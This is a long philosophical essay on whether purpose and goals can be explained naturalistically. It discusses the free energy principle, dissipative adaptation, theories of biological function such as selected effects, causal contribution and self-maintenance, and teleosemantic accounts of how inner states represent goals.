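Defenders read the first reduction in F as inference, because it comes from a better estimate, and the second as pursuit of a goal, because it comes from changing what the receptor registers. But the model determines which goal. If it gave food a probability of only 0.1, a silent receptor would have the lower surprisal, and the same rule would drive the bacterium away from food. The model's probabilities therefore play the role that desires play in other theories.

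The principle connects this quantity to persistence in two steps. First, a thing that lasts keeps returning to a limited set of states, its attractor. If p(x) is the probability of finding it in state x, its surprisal there is −log p(x), so it is usually in states of low surprisal. This step is close to a definition, and Friston and colleagues call the principle "(almost) tautological". The second step needs a Markov blanket, a set of states that statistically separates the inside of a system from the outside. Once one knows the blanket's state, the inside gives no further information about the outside. Each blanket state then corresponds to a most likely internal state and a probability distribution over outside states. A theorist can match the two and treat the internal state as if it were a belief about the outside. *Design, Cups, and Blankets* (2026) says only that one can model a system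 that maintains its structure "as if" it minimised free energy.

The argument for purpose from free energy resembles the one from least action. It holds that whatever persists behaves as if it lowered its free energy, that lowering free energy amounts to inferring and acting on what one expects, and that whatever persists therefore has aims. The second step is doubtful because a calculation that fits a system's behaviour need not take place inside the system, just as a particle following the path of least action does not compare paths. The minimising may also add little to the dynamics, since in Friston and colleagues' account the path of least action is simply the one the system takes when random fluctuations are zero.

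Beni and Friston accept part of this. They hold that even a cooling cup of tea is goal-directed in a basic sense, but that "you and I can have 'goals', but the weather cannot". In their view, the difference is that some systems have models of what would follow from their possible actions. Someone who adds milk to her tea expects the milk to make it cool enough to drink. Such a system minimises *expected* free energy, roughly the cost it expects from an action minus the information it expects to gain. This makes it a much better candidate for having a goal, but it differs from the tea because it can represent a future outcome, an ability that persistence alone does not provide.

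### How widely does the free energy principle apply?

Critics also dispute the mathematics. *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle* (2020) finds that three of the six steps in an early version of the argument do not hold in general, so the argument fails to show that internal states encode beliefs about the outside. *Some interesting observations on the free energy principle* (2020) replies that the principle covers only blankets that arise from sparse coupling, where no part of a system is influenced by all the others, and that with this restriction the counterexamples do not contradict any of the argument's assumptions. It acknowledges that early versions did not state the restriction explicitly.

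In *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?* (2021), Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues tested the restricted version on the simplest suitable systems: linear, noisy and weakly coupled ones. They found that a boundary through which all influences must pass is usually not a Markov blanket, because effects travel round the loop between system and surroundings and leave the inside and outside correlated. The conditions held only in a narrow range of cases where the agent and its environment affected each other symmetrically, which is rare for living things.

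The other result is more damaging to the reading of the principle as a description of aims. The principle concerns a system's average flow for a given state of the blanket, and this average ignores how the system got there. In one example, a system spirals in towards a resting point while its average flow points away from it. A system can therefore appear, on average, to increase or decrease some quantity while doing the opposite.

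In *Sparse coupling and Markov blankets* (2022), Heins and Da Costa respond to the first result by deriving exactly when sparse coupling produces a blanket in systems whose long-run states follow a bell curve. They leave open whether realistic models meet these conditions. *On Bayesian Mechanics* (2022) says nearly all physical systems have blankets, and cites a conjecture that large, sparsely coupled random systems do. *One person's modus ponens* (2022) gives a similar reply to critics who say some interesting systems lack blankets, but it relies on work that counts "soft" blankets, which let some influence through.

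*A Mathematical Walkthrough and Discussion of the Free Energy Principle* (2021) points out that X-rays and gravity act on neurons without passing through the senses, so the assumptions can hold only approximately for real boundaries. Flames and organisms are a further problem because they constantly replace the matter that makes up their boundaries. *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* (2025) answers that blankets can move, and that a version of the principle about whole paths need not assume a steady state.

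These replies may well justify using the principle to model things, but they don't support it as a theory of goals. The more systems have blankets, the less having one can explain why the bacterium has a goal and the cup of tea, in most people's view, does not.

### Dissipative adaptation

The physicist Jeremy England suggested that matter can come to suit its surroundings without natural selection. His starting point is a result about fluctuating systems at a temperature T, which *Thermodynamics and the Origin of Life* (2022) gives as

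π[γ] / π*[γ*] = exp(ΔQ/kT)

The left side compares the probability of a path γ with that of the same path run backwards, ΔQ is the heat released along γ, and k is Boltzmann's constant. A change that releases 10kT of heat is about 22,000 times as likely as its reversal.

Now suppose an outside force, such as an oscillating field, drives the system. Some arrangements of its parts absorb more work from the force than others. If an arrangement uses that work to change shape and then releases it as heat, the change is hard to undo. Over time, such changes may accumulate and leave the system well matched to the force. *Quantum dissipative adaptation* (2021) summarises the idea: the most likely and lasting states tend to have a history of exceptionally high work absorption, followed by the release of heat. It derives a similar result for a simple quantum system.

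The equation proves less than this. It compares a path with its reversal, and a path can be far more likely than its reversal but still less likely than another path from the same starting point. *Statistical Physics of Adaptation* (2014) offers the wider claim as a general hypothesis. It also notes a puzzle: a structure that is good at absorbing work must use that work to change its shape, which might make it worse at absorbing work. Self-replication would solve this, because a structure can change the system by copying itself.

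Simulations give the hypothesis some support. Kachman, Owen and England modelled a toy chemistry in which particles reacted under an oscillating force. Structures formed that resonated with the force, and the extra work they absorbed helped stabilise them. This shows that the effect can occur, though not how common it is in real chemistry.

Even when a structure does absorb work well, it need not have absorption as a goal. The match between structure and force results from what happened to the structure in the past. If the frequency of the force changes, the structure need not do anything to restore its intake, and may simply absorb less until random changes happen to produce another arrangement. Absorbing work effectively can also destroy the structure, as when a singer's note shatters a wine glass. Organisms often pursue their goals by taking in less energy, as a lizard does when it moves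 out of the midday sun.

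## What a part is for: selection, causal contribution and self-maintenance

A heart in ventricular fibrillation quivers and pumps no blood. The quivering can sustain itself for a time, so we cannot tell from the dynamics alone that the heart is failing. A cardiologist calls this a failure because a heart is for pumping blood. Claims about function therefore seem to provide the standard for failure that attractors and minimum principles lack, and they apply even to organisms that presumably want nothing, such as bacteria. But they help to naturalise purpose only if whatever makes them true does not itself involve a purpose.

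### Plankton, light and predators

Behaviour can have a function as well as a goal, and the two are often the same. Okasha gives the example of a bird's courtship dance, whose function and goal are both to attract a mate. The philosopher Larry Wright argued in 1973 that they can differ, using the example of freshwater plankton that move up and down in the water each day. Experiments with artificial light can show that the plankton are keeping the light around them roughly constant, so Wright took this to be the goal. He thought the function was to keep their oxygen supply constant, because the supply normally varies with the sunlight.

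Okasha corrects the biology, noting that oxygen is unlikely to be the benefit. The leading hypothesis is that the plankton migrate to avoid predators. *Animal behavior is central in shaping the realized diel light niche* fits this hypothesis. It reports that migrating animals commonly stay below a certain light intensity, respond quickly when clouds pass over, and spend the day in deeper water to avoid predators that rely on light. But the goal may vary with conditions. *Size-structured risk assessments govern Daphnia migration* describes a genus of water fleas that swim towards visible light and stay near the surface, where algae are most plentiful, unless ultraviolet radiation or predators threaten them.

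Wright's point still stands if safety replaces oxygen. Okasha agrees that a function can be something that merely accompanies the goal, but he is more doubtful about cases in which the function is an effect of reaching the goal. If a behaviour leads to a goal and the goal leads to a benefit, then reaching the goal is beneficial too, and which step counts as the function is partly a matter of convention. The plankton may be such a case, since dim light itself helps to hide them. Function and goal differ more clearly in bacteria, which swim towards a chemical that triggers their receptors even if it does not nourish them. Natural selection favoured this behaviour because it led to food.

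### Three demands on a theory of function

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists three things that philosophers usually want from a theory of function, although not everyone accepts all of them:

- It should distinguish functions from lucky side effects. Noses hold up glasses, but most people would deny that noses are for holding up glasses.
- It should allow for malfunction, so that a part can have a function it fails to perform. Garson, in *Function and Teleology*, points out that knowledge of such failures guides medicine, for example in kidney disease and multiple sclerosis.
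- It should explain why the part is there. That hearts pump blood seems to help explain why animals have hearts, while the thumping noise they make does not.

A malformed organ is a good test of the demand about malfunction. Some people are born with one healthy kidney and one so malformed that it has never filtered any blood. Doctors would still say the malformed kidney is for filtering blood.

### From Wright's analysis to selected effects

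Wright proposed that the function of X is Z when two things are true:

1. X is there because it does Z.
2. Z is a consequence of X's being there.

Hearts are there because they pump blood, and blood circulates because hearts are there. Wright's analysis also correctly denies that noses have the function of holding up glasses. Holding up glasses may help someone who wants to read, but it is not why people have noses. Godfrey-Smith credits Wright with refuting in this way every theory on which contributing to a goal is enough for having a function.

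Wright's analysis wrongly implies that the malformed kidney is not for filtering blood. The kidney has never filtered blood, so filtering is not a consequence of its being there. The analysis also attributes functions to things that have none. The philosopher Christopher Boorse imagined a hose that leaks a gas, which knocks out the scientist who was about to repair it. The leak is still there because it releases the gas, and the release of the gas is a consequence of the leak, but the leak is not for anything.

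Ruth Millikan, Karen Neander and others avoided both problems by applying the idea to a line of descent. On their theory, a trait's function is the effect for which natural selection favoured earlier instances of the trait. Animals whose hearts pumped well left more descendants, and the descendants inherited similar hearts, so present-day hearts exist partly because earlier hearts pumped. The earlier hearts also thumped, but selection did not favour them for that. The malformed kidney has the function of filtering blood because it belongs to a lineage of organs that selection favoured for filtering. The leak has no function because it has no such lineage.

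One of several objections to this theory comes from the philosopher Paul Davies, who argued that it leaves no room for malfunction after all. If an organ counts as a kidney because of its function, then an organ that cannot filter blood is not a kidney, so it cannot be a malfunctioning one. Ema Sullivan-Bissett answered by classifying organs partly by their structure. This seems reasonable, since anatomists can recognise a malformed kidney without seeing it work.

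Another objection is that William Harvey identified the heart's function in 1616, long before anyone had heard of natural selection. Neander replied that the theory is an analysis of present-day biologists' concepts, not Harvey's. Millikan replied that she was proposing a theory of what functions are, not analysing anyone's concept. On such a theory, Harvey could have been right about the heart's function without knowing that it depended on selection.

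It is harder to settle which past effects matter. Feathers may have spread at first because they helped animals attract mates, then because they kept them warm, and later because they helped them fly. Godfrey-Smith suggested that only fairly recent selection counts. In 2022, Joshua Christie and colleagues also raised the problem that some traits are beneficial while rare but harmful once common, so explaining them by a single benefit may be misleading. Okasha replied that this matters less if evolution usually settles at a stable equilibrium. Garson replied that citing part of a trait's contribution is often enough to explain why it is there.

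The theory also separates a part's function from what the part does now. A part that became useless only recently still has its function, and if an exact duplicate of an animal formed by accident, its parts would have no functions. Mossio, Saborido and Moreno (2009), in *An Organizational Account of Biological Functions*, consider this the theory's crucial weakness, because biologists who state an organ's function normally mean to say something about how the organism works.

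### Cummins's causal contributions

The philosopher Robert Cummins argued in 1975 that we state a part's function to explain how a system does something. He complained that earlier writers had assumed, without argument, that we do it to explain why the part is there. For example, the body can deliver oxygen to its tissues because the heart pumps, the lungs take in oxygen and the vessels carry blood. The heart can pump because of what its valves and chambers do. On this account, a part's function is its contribution to some capacity of the system that contains it.

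This account is useful when scientists know little about a part's history. The philosopher Ron Amundson and the biologist George Lauder argued that palaeontologists need it because they usually cannot find out what selection favoured in an extinct animal but can often work out how its jaw moved. The account applies equally well to a car, whose pistons contribute to its capacity to carry people.

But the causal-contribution account does not distinguish functions from lucky side effects. A nose contributes to its owner's capacity to wear glasses, so on this account holding them up is one of its functions. The account also does not allow for malfunction, and Cummins explicitly rejected the demand that it should. The malformed kidney just lacks the function of filtering blood. In ventricular fibrillation, each patch of heart muscle helps to keep the quivering going, and someone explaining the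 quivering could call this the muscle's function. The account therefore cannot show that fibrillation is a failure unless one has already decided that pumping is the capacity that matters.

John Bigelow and Robert Pargetter tried to specify the relevant capacity by defining a function as an effect that tends to help a creature survive, which excludes the contribution to fibrillation. But Mossio and colleagues repeat the philosopher Peter McLaughlin's objection that almost any effect of a part would help in some possible situation. Limiting the definition to a creature's natural habitat does little to answer this objection, because habitats contain many unlikely situations.

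Several philosophers, including Millikan and Godfrey-Smith, conclude that biologists use two concepts of function, one to explain why a trait exists and another to explain how it contributes to what an organism can do. That may well be true of biology. But only the first concept sets a standard for how a part should behave, and it depends on the distant past, whereas the second describes the living body.

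### Kant's organisms and self-production

The self-maintenance account tries to find both an explanation and a standard in how a living system works now. The idea goes back to Kant's *Critique of the Power of Judgment* (1790). *Organisms as Agents* (Nahas, 2025) explains that Kant saw in both organisms and artefacts an intricate order that is very unlikely to arise from the powers of matter alone. But a knife gets its purpose from the person who makes or uses it, whereas an organism seems to direct its own growth, repair and reproduction. Kant explained this by treating each part of an organism as both a means and an end for the others. A tree grows its leaves, for instance, and the leaves keep the tree alive. The wheels of a watch move one another, but none makes or repairs another.

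Kant offered this as a principle for investigating organisms, not as knowledge of what they really are. He thought it absurd to hope that anyone would ever explain even a blade of grass by natural laws that no intention had ordered. According to *With Kant, Beyond Kant*, defenders of the self-maintenance account often cite his description of an "organised and self-organising being" as a forerunner of their view. Unlike Kant, they think science can show that such beings exist and explain how they work.

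In the early 1970s, the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela called living systems *autopoietic*, meaning self-producing. A cell's chemical reactions make the molecules of its membrane, and the membrane keeps the reacting chemicals concentrated enough for the reactions to continue. Maturana and Varela denied that this gave a cell any purpose. They regarded purpose as something an observer adds. Varela later changed his mind and, with Andreas Weber, argued for a view much closer to Kant's.

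### How the heart and the body keep each other going

Mossio and colleagues turned these ideas into a definition of function. A trait has a function in a system if it meets three conditions:

- The trait helps to maintain the system's organisation.
- This organisation helps to produce and maintain the trait.
- The system is *differentiated*, meaning that it produces several distinct structures that help to maintain it in different ways.

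The heart meets all three. By pumping blood, it brings nutrients to the body's cells, removes their waste, and helps keep the body's temperature and acidity steady. The body in turn maintains the heart. Heart muscle gets its oxygen from blood the heart pumps into the coronary arteries, and starts to die within about half an hour if that supply stops. The lungs put oxygen into this blood, and the bone marrow replaces its worn-out red cells. The lungs and marrow make different contributions from the heart's, and they and the heart depend on each other.

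"Because it pumps blood" is a causal explanation of why there is a heart in this body. It does not require backward causation, because today's pumping helps explain why the heart will still be there tomorrow. But the heart's pumping does not explain why a heart began to form in the embryo. Explaining that requires looking to the embryo's organisation or its ancestors.

Mossio and Bich (2014) describe the loop in terms of constraints. A constraint is a structure that channels a flow of matter or energy, as the wall of an artery directs the blood. It lasts longer than the process it channels, but it eventually wears out. When the constraints in a system depend on one another for maintenance, the system has what they call *closure*. The system is still open to its surroundings, because it needs food and oxygen, but these maintain it only because its own constraints direct them.

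The conditions also separate functions from other effects:

| Item | Does it help to maintain the organism? | Does the organism produce it? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| A working kidney | Yes | Yes | Has a function |
| Oxygen in the air | Yes | No | Useful, but without a function |
| A kidney that cannot filter | No | Yes | Dysfunctional |
| The heart's thumping | No | Yes | Side effect |

A part can have a function even if the organism could survive without it. People can live without sight, but someone who loses it has to find new ways of getting around and obtaining food. Mossio and colleagues describe this as a shift from one *regime* of self-maintenance to another. The eyes had a function because the earlier regime depended on them.

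The account is less successful with noses. Glasses may help someone who relies on them to find food and avoid traffic, and this helps to maintain her body, including her nose. Mossio and colleagues therefore accept that holding up glasses can be a function of the nose, though only a secondary one. Its primary function is to warm and moisten air, because that contributes to a more basic regime of self-maintenance. People who thought it was just lucky that noses hold up glasses will think this account counts too many effects as functions, although the ranking preserves some of the distinction between functions and lucky effects.

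The malformed kidney is a harder case. It gets the same two answers in the table as the thumping of the heart, so something else must make it dysfunctional. Mossio and colleagues say it is dysfunctional because the person belongs to a class of systems in which kidneys filter blood. But she has never had two working kidneys, so her own organisation does not show that the second one should filter. If she belongs to the class because of her ancestors, the account depends on history after all. If she belongs to it because she resembles other people, it is unclear why their kidneys should be the standard for hers.

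### Deacon's minimal case

Even bacteria are too complicated to show clearly how a self-maintaining loop could arise from simpler processes. Deacon and García-Valdecasas therefore use a hypothetical system called an autogen, which Deacon modelled on a virus. It couples two self-organising processes, each of which would stop if it ran alone.

One of the processes is reciprocal catalysis, in which molecule A speeds up the formation of molecule B, and B speeds up the formation of A. Where both are present, their numbers grow rapidly until the raw materials run low or the molecules drift too far apart. In the other process, certain molecules fit together into a closed shell, much as the proteins of a virus do, but only while enough of them are nearby.

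Suppose the reactions that make A and B produce shell molecules as a by-product. Shells then form most readily where the reactions are fastest, and they tend to enclose some of A and B. A closed shell stops the reactions before they use up the raw materials, and it keeps A and B from drifting apart. If the shell breaks where raw materials are plentiful, the reactions restart and produce more shell molecules, which form a new shell. If the contents spill widely enough, two autogens may form instead of one.

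Deacon and García-Valdecasas contrast the autogen with ordinary self-organisation, such as a whirlpool that ends sooner because it drains the bath. In an autogen, each of two coupled processes creates the conditions the other needs and stops it from running to exhaustion. They conclude that this coupling is enough for teleology.

An autogen differs from a marble in a bowl because it makes the parts it needs for its own recovery. The marble recovers from a push because of the bowl's shape, which it does nothing to produce or maintain. An autogen can also fail to recover, for example if its shell breaks in pure water and its contents disperse. But an intact autogen is almost inert and needs no continuous flow of energy, so the state it returns to does not fit Heylighen's definition of a goal as a far-from-equilibrium attractor. Someone who doubts that chemical systems can have goals may also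 accept every step of the model and regard the result as just an unusually good self-repair mechanism.

### Candle flames and storms

A candle flame also helps to maintain itself. It keeps the temperature high enough for combustion, vaporises wax, and creates air currents that bring in oxygen and carry away waste gases. Mossio and colleagues argue that nothing in the flame has a function, because the flame lacks differentiation. It contains many kinds of molecule, but they all contribute to a single structure, the flame itself. A cell, by contrast, produces a membrane, enzymes and DNA, which help to maintain it in different ways.

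In 2009, however, they held that a flame has closure and that closure is enough to ground norms, so a flame without functional parts could still behave as it should or fail to. Saborido, Mossio and Moreno (2011) reserved the word "closure" for systems with several mutually dependent constraints, but still wrote that a flame "must behave in a specific way" because it would otherwise cease to exist, and treated this as a norm. Many people would take the idea that a flame is subject to norms as a reason to doubt that self-maintenance alone creates them.

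Storms are a harder case for the requirement of differentiation. A mature hurricane has a ring of thunderstorms around its eye, an inflow of moist air near the sea and an outflow high above. Each helps to sustain the others, and the hurricane generates them all. Defenders of the requirement could answer that these are regions of one circulation, whereas an enzyme is a separate structure that outlasts the reactions it controls. This physical difference is one of degree, since the thunderstorm ring also outlasts the air that passes through it. Defenders may have to accept that some storms have parts with very simple functions.

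### Organs that serve offspring

Pacific salmon die soon after they spawn. Their reproductive organs do nothing to keep them alive, and the effort of spawning helps kill them. Yet few biologists would deny that these organs have a function.

Gerhard Schlosser and McLaughlin tried to deal with reproduction by focusing on the trait. On their accounts, a trait has a function if its effect helps to produce the same type of trait again, whether in the same organism or in a new one. For example, sperm fertilise an egg, and the resulting male eventually produces sperm. Saborido and colleagues object that a cancer might have functions on this view, because it also promotes its own continuation, at the expense of the body. Some cells in an embryo present the opposite problem, because they serve the body by dying on cue to separate its fingers. Both cases suggest that function depends on a trait's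 contribution to the whole organism.

The philosopher Craig Delancey accepted two definitions of function, one for parts that sustain themselves within an organism and another for parts that bring about new instances of themselves in its offspring. Saborido and colleagues prefer a single definition, based on what a part contributes to the self-maintenance of an organisation that continues across generations. Reproductive organs contribute to this even if each organism soon dies.

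According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Marc Artiga and Manolo Martínez object that this account has the same historical structure as Wright's analysis. They seem to be right about reproductive organs. A salmon has them because of what its parents' organs did, not because of anything its own have done. The account would still differ from the selected-effects theory, because it would not require competition. Even if every salmon had always had equally good organs, leaving no differences for selection to act on, the organs would have helped to maintain the lineage.

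### Torpedoes, hammers and household pumps

Artefacts do not usually maintain themselves. A torpedo's sensor helps it reach a ship, but the torpedo does not produce or repair the sensor, and reaching the ship destroys the torpedo and its sensor. *A Matter of Time* takes the common view that users and designers give hammers and thermostats their functions, whereas an organism's purposes are internal to it. On this view, the torpedo's parts have functions only because of what its makers wanted.

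Nahas argues that this is the right order of explanation. An artefact's function depends on its contribution to some agent's goal, so philosophers cannot use artefacts to explain what it is for an organism to have goals. This is a serious objection to the tradition that began with the torpedo and the thermostat. The objection is compatible with artefacts having purposes of their own, since a machine that rebuilt its worn parts could meet all three of Mossio and colleagues' conditions.

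The boundary is also less sharp than it looks. A household may depend on a pump for its water and therefore repair it. If the household counts as a self-maintaining system, the household and the pump help to maintain each other, as a body and a heart do. Mossio and colleagues expect that their account will eventually cover artefacts. But people repair the pump because they want water, so an account extended in this way would still have to mention their goals to explain the pump's purpose.

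### Whether continued existence yields a norm

Mossio and colleagues argue that a self-maintaining system must behave in certain ways to keep existing, and that this determines what it is supposed to do. This does not follow, because something can be necessary for a result without the result being a standard. For example, iron must reach about 1,538°C to melt, but that does not mean it is supposed to melt.

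They reply, in effect, that organisms are special because an organism's existence depends on its own activity. This is true, but that activity also causes waste, ageing and, for the salmon, death. They therefore need a reason to measure an organism's parts by their contribution to survival rather than to ageing. The best reason seems to be that only the contribution to survival helps to explain why the parts are still there. For example, a heart persists because it pumps, and the gradual wear from pumping plays no part in that explanation.

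This yields a standard in a modest sense. Whether a part is working or failing depends on facts about the organism, not on what anyone thinks of it, but the standard doesn't give anyone a reason to keep the organism alive. A doctor treating a patient for a tapeworm can agree that the hooks on the worm's head work perfectly and still want to get rid of the worm. Likewise, on the selected-effects theory, the fact that selection favoured an effect in the past doesn't show that anyone ought to bring it about now.

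Raz's diagnosis of people who neglect the means to their own ends also needs a standard of proper functioning. Either theory might supply one if the capacity to reason has a function. We would then judge that capacity as we judge a kidney, by whether it performs its function. A person who fell short of the standard would have a faulty capacity to reason, but would not necessarily have ignored a reason.

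### A good of its own

Bedau held that a goal-directed system must pursue something good, but he left open how to explain what is good for a plant without mentioning the plant's natural ends. McLaughlin offers a way to do this. In his account, a part has a function only if its effect benefits the system and that benefit helps to produce or maintain the part. If an organism characteristically reproduces itself, in the broad sense that includes renewing its own body, then whatever helps it do so is good for it. Water, for example, is good for a plant because the plant uses it to rebuild itself.

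In this sense, a bacterium has a good of its own that does not depend on anyone's interests, while a torpedo does not, even when its owners would like it to survive. McLaughlin accepts that a nonliving system could also have a good of its own if it reproduced itself, so an autogen presumably would.

What is good for a system in this sense does not determine its goals. Food is good for a person on hunger strike, but her goal is to go without it. The self-maintenance account also does not settle whether the plankton are seeking dim light or safety, because keeping to dim light and avoiding predators both help them survive.

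It also does not show that the system feels anything. The conditions for having a function or a good concern only which parts and processes depend on which others, so a plant could meet them whether or not it feels. Likewise, while a patient is unconscious under a general anaesthetic, her kidneys continue to filter her blood, and this is good for her although she feels nothing.

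## Teleosemantics: how an inner state can represent a goal

A thermostat set to 20°C may keep a room at 17°C all winter, yet its goal still seems to be 20°C, and the obvious reason is the position of its dial. An inner state might also determine the goal in the other cases of failure: the torpedo that sank before reaching its target ship, the dog that never got out of the cave, and the scientists who looked for an element that doesn't exist. The goal would then be whatever the inner state represents, whether or not the behaviour achieves it.

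A dial setting stands for 20°C partly because someone printed numbers around the dial. A dog's inner states have no such labels, so what they represent needs another explanation. Teleosemantics is a family of theories that try to explain what an inner state represents by its function, meaning what the state, or the system that makes or uses it, is for. Most of these theories take functions to be selected effects.

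### From programs to representations

Mayr's view that a program gives a process its goal was an early version of this idea. By "program" he mainly meant instructions in DNA, which natural selection built up over many generations. Since many animals learn, he distinguished closed programs, which the genes fix completely, from open programs, which experience can modify.

Nagel found the notion of an open program obscure. He also thought Mayr's distinctions gave the wrong result for clocks, which Mayr wanted to include even though they run automatically under physical law, like the processes he wanted to exclude. Okasha objects that the genome is not a fixed set of instructions that starts and guides a process, because whether a cell uses a particular gene often depends on conditions around the cell.

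Andrew Woodfield proposed that the core of having a goal is wanting something, and that people extend the idea to inner states that resemble wanting. Nagel replied that nothing in a tadpole's genes resembles a desire to become a frog. In 1979 the philosopher Frederick Adams combined an inner state with feedback, arguing that a goal-directed system has a state that represents the goal, it receives information about its present condition, and this information causes it to reduce the difference between that condition and the goal. A thermostat has all three features. The room that warms itself through a thin wall next to a tank of water has no state that represents 20°C, so Adams's account excludes it, along with the marble in the bowl.

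Okasha similarly argues that if goal-directed processes have anything in common, the best candidate is an inner representation of the end that helps to produce the process. The representation need not be conscious. He prefers this account to Mayr's program because cognitive science already relies on representations, and because a person's conscious aim is clearly one kind of representation. He is less sure that this account covers the growth of a tadpole, since the tadpole's genes would have to represent a frog.

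On this view, behaviour can be misleading evidence of a goal. Okasha describes *Portia* spiders, which make long detours to reach their prey, even when this means losing sight of it, and seem to survey the route beforehand. Experiments suggest that the spider chooses its direction at each moment by a simple rule about whether horizontal lines are in view, rather than by planning. The spider may still represent its prey, but the detour alone does not show that it represents the route.

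### How a state can be wrong

The philosopher Roderick Chisholm doubted that any physical relation could connect a thought to its object. Water can run down a hill only if the hill exists, but someone can hope to meet a unicorn even though unicorns don't exist. A theory of representation also has to allow for mistakes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* gives the example of a person who glimpses crumpled paper blowing down the street and takes it for a cat.

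The simplest physical theory is that an inner state represents whatever causes it. But suppose someone takes crumpled paper for a cat. Since the paper caused the state, the state represents cats or crumpled paper, and the person has made no mistake because crumpled paper was there. The cause of any other apparent mistake would also become part of what the state represents.

Appealing to functions avoids this result because a thing can have a function it fails to perform, as a malformed kidney does. The basic claim of teleosemantics is that the standards for correct representation derive from the standards for a working biological system. If part of the visual system has the function of producing a certain state when a cat is present, that state represents a cat even when paper sets it off. *Mental representation, naturalism, and teleosemantics* describes the aim as showing how the inner states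 of "a wholly physical agent" could represent the world as a matter of objective fact. These standards, like those for a working kidney, do not imply that anyone ought to do anything.

### The frog and the dark speck

A frog flicks out its tongue at anything small and dark that moves past its eyes in the right way. This is often a fly in the wild, but it may be a pellet in a laboratory. A certain brain state occurs before the frog snaps, and philosophers have argued for decades about what that state represents.

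Karen Neander focused on the mechanism that produces the state. Selection favoured the frog's visual system partly because small, dark, moving things caused it to enter this state. The system has never responded to nutrition as such, so selection cannot have favoured it for doing that. She concluded that the state represents something small, dark and moving, and that this fits how neuroscientists explain the frog's vision.

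Ruth Millikan argued that what the state represents depends on the mechanism that uses it, here the one that catches prey. That mechanism's function is to feed the frog, and in the past it did so only when there was food where the frog snapped. The state therefore represents frog food. It could represent food even if most specks that frogs snapped at were not food, provided that enough were.

| What triggers the state | Neander: "something small, dark and moving" | Millikan: "frog food" |
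|---|---|---|
| A fly | Correct | Correct |
| A dark pellet | Correct | Incorrect |
| An experimenter's hand, in a frog with brain damage | Incorrect | Incorrect |

Fred Dretske also began with how the state is produced. In his sense, one thing indicates another if the first never occurs without the second under the prevailing conditions. A ringing doorbell indicates that someone is at the door, but it would stop doing so if squirrels began to ring doorbells. A state represents what it has the function of indicating, so it can be wrong once conditions change.

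Dretske saw a difficulty in some marine bacteria that die in oxygen-rich water. They contain tiny magnets, which line up with the earth's magnetic field and so guide them down to mud with little oxygen. A bar magnet held above them will guide them up into the water that kills them. The tiny magnets have then indicated wrongly if their function is to indicate where there is little oxygen, but they have worked perfectly if their function is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field. In 1986 Dretske proposed that only creatures that can learn new ways to detect the same thing have states with a definite content, because no fixed list of nearby signals would then match the state. This requirement would deny definite content to many innate perceptions, and he later dropped it.

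David Papineau, like Millikan, explains the content of an organism's inner states by how the organism uses them. But he thinks that if an animal doesn't have separate beliefs and desires, as frogs may not, there may be no fact about exactly what its inner states represent.

### States that describe and states that direct

A state that represents food in front of the frog describes how things are, but a goal needs a state that represents how things are to be. In *Teleosemantics*, Papineau holds that every representation, including a hope or a fear, divides the possibilities into those that fit it and those that do not. In *Teleosemantics and the hard problem of content*, Mann and Pain (2021) explain how beliefs and desires differ when the world does not fit them. The belief is false and needs revising, while the desire is unsatisfied, and only a change in the world will satisfy it.

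We can use functions to distinguish descriptive from directive content. A state has descriptive content if the system that produces it has the function of making it match the world, and directive content if the system that uses it has the function of making the world match it.

Millikan argued that the simplest signals describe a situation and direct a response at the same time. She called them "pushmi-pullyu" representations, after the two-headed animal in the Doctor Dolittle stories. The angle and length of a returning honeybee's dance correspond to the direction and distance of the flowers it has found. The dance describes where the food is and also directs other bees there. The description is false if the flowers have gone, and the other bees fail to carry out the instruction if they fly the wrong way. A person, by contrast, can know where the food is without wanting to go there, and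 can later use the same knowledge to avoid the place.

Papineau's account of people begins with desires. A desire is for the effect that is its biological purpose, meaning the effect for which some selection process favoured that desire or the ability to form it. A belief then represents whatever must be true for the resulting actions to satisfy the desire. Suppose a desire for food and a belief together send someone to the fridge. If going there will satisfy the desire only when the fridge contains food, the belief is that there is food in the fridge.

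Most philosophers who want to naturalise desire seem to assume that some version of this approach will work. Schulte (2019) argues in *Naturalizing the content of desire* that the assumption is unjustified and that the subject has had too little attention.

### An ant that misses its nest

The step from a function to a goal is easier to follow in an ant than in a person. Desert ants of the genus *Cataglyphis* wander in search of food, then run almost straight home. They can do this because their nervous systems keep a running record of the distance and direction to the nest.

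Suppose that an ant finds a dead fly 30 metres east and 40 metres north of its nest. Its record now corresponds to a run of 30 metres west and 40 metres south, which is 50 metres in a straight line. An experimenter picks the ant up and puts it down 20 metres further east. The ant still runs 30 metres west and 40 metres south. It ends up on a patch of sand 20 metres east of the nest and starts to search there.

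We can find the ant's goal by looking at the system that uses the record, which steers the ant until the distance left on the record is zero. Selection favoured this system because running down the record usually brought earlier ants to their nests. So the system's function is to bring the ant to the nest, and the record's directive content is the nest. The displaced ant was trying to get home, even though its steering system, working normally, took it to an empty patch of sand. The record also has descriptive content, which became false when the experimenter moved the ant.

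The ant's record can have content even if no ant has ever run home from that exact spot before, because selection favoured a general rule for matching records to places. The particular record gets its content from that rule and from the ant's journey that day.

### Which effect is the goal?

The ant's steering system brings the ant home, reduces the record to zero, gets the ant out of the sun and helps the colony to reproduce. Selection favoured the system for all of these effects, so it is unclear why only the nest should count as the goal.

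Jerry Fodor raised an early version of this problem. If flies and small dark moving things always go together where frogs live, he argued, selection for catching one is equally selection for catching the other. The usual reply is that selection is only for features that make a causal difference. This excludes side effects, such as the thumping of the heart, but it does not single out one effect in a series of useful ones. Neander gave the example of an antelope with a gene that alters its haemoglobin. The antelope takes up more oxygen, so it can live on higher ground, where it finds better pasture and becomes healthier. Each step helped to spread the gene.

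For perception, Neander proposed a way to choose among the links in such a series. A frog's eyes respond to a fly by responding to the light it reflects, and not the other way round, so the state represents the fly's visible features rather than the light. The same rule seems to favour the nest over a zero on the ant's record, because reducing the record is a means of getting home. But getting home is a means of surviving, and surviving is a means of reproducing, so the rule would also favour reproduction over the nest. This problem does not arise in perception, because the frog cannot respond to nutrition at all. A theory of goals needs a similar limit. It might count only outcomes that the system can register and that make it stop, as an ant stops searching when it finds the entrance. This would exclude reproduction, though a fake entrance with the right smell might then satisfy the goal.

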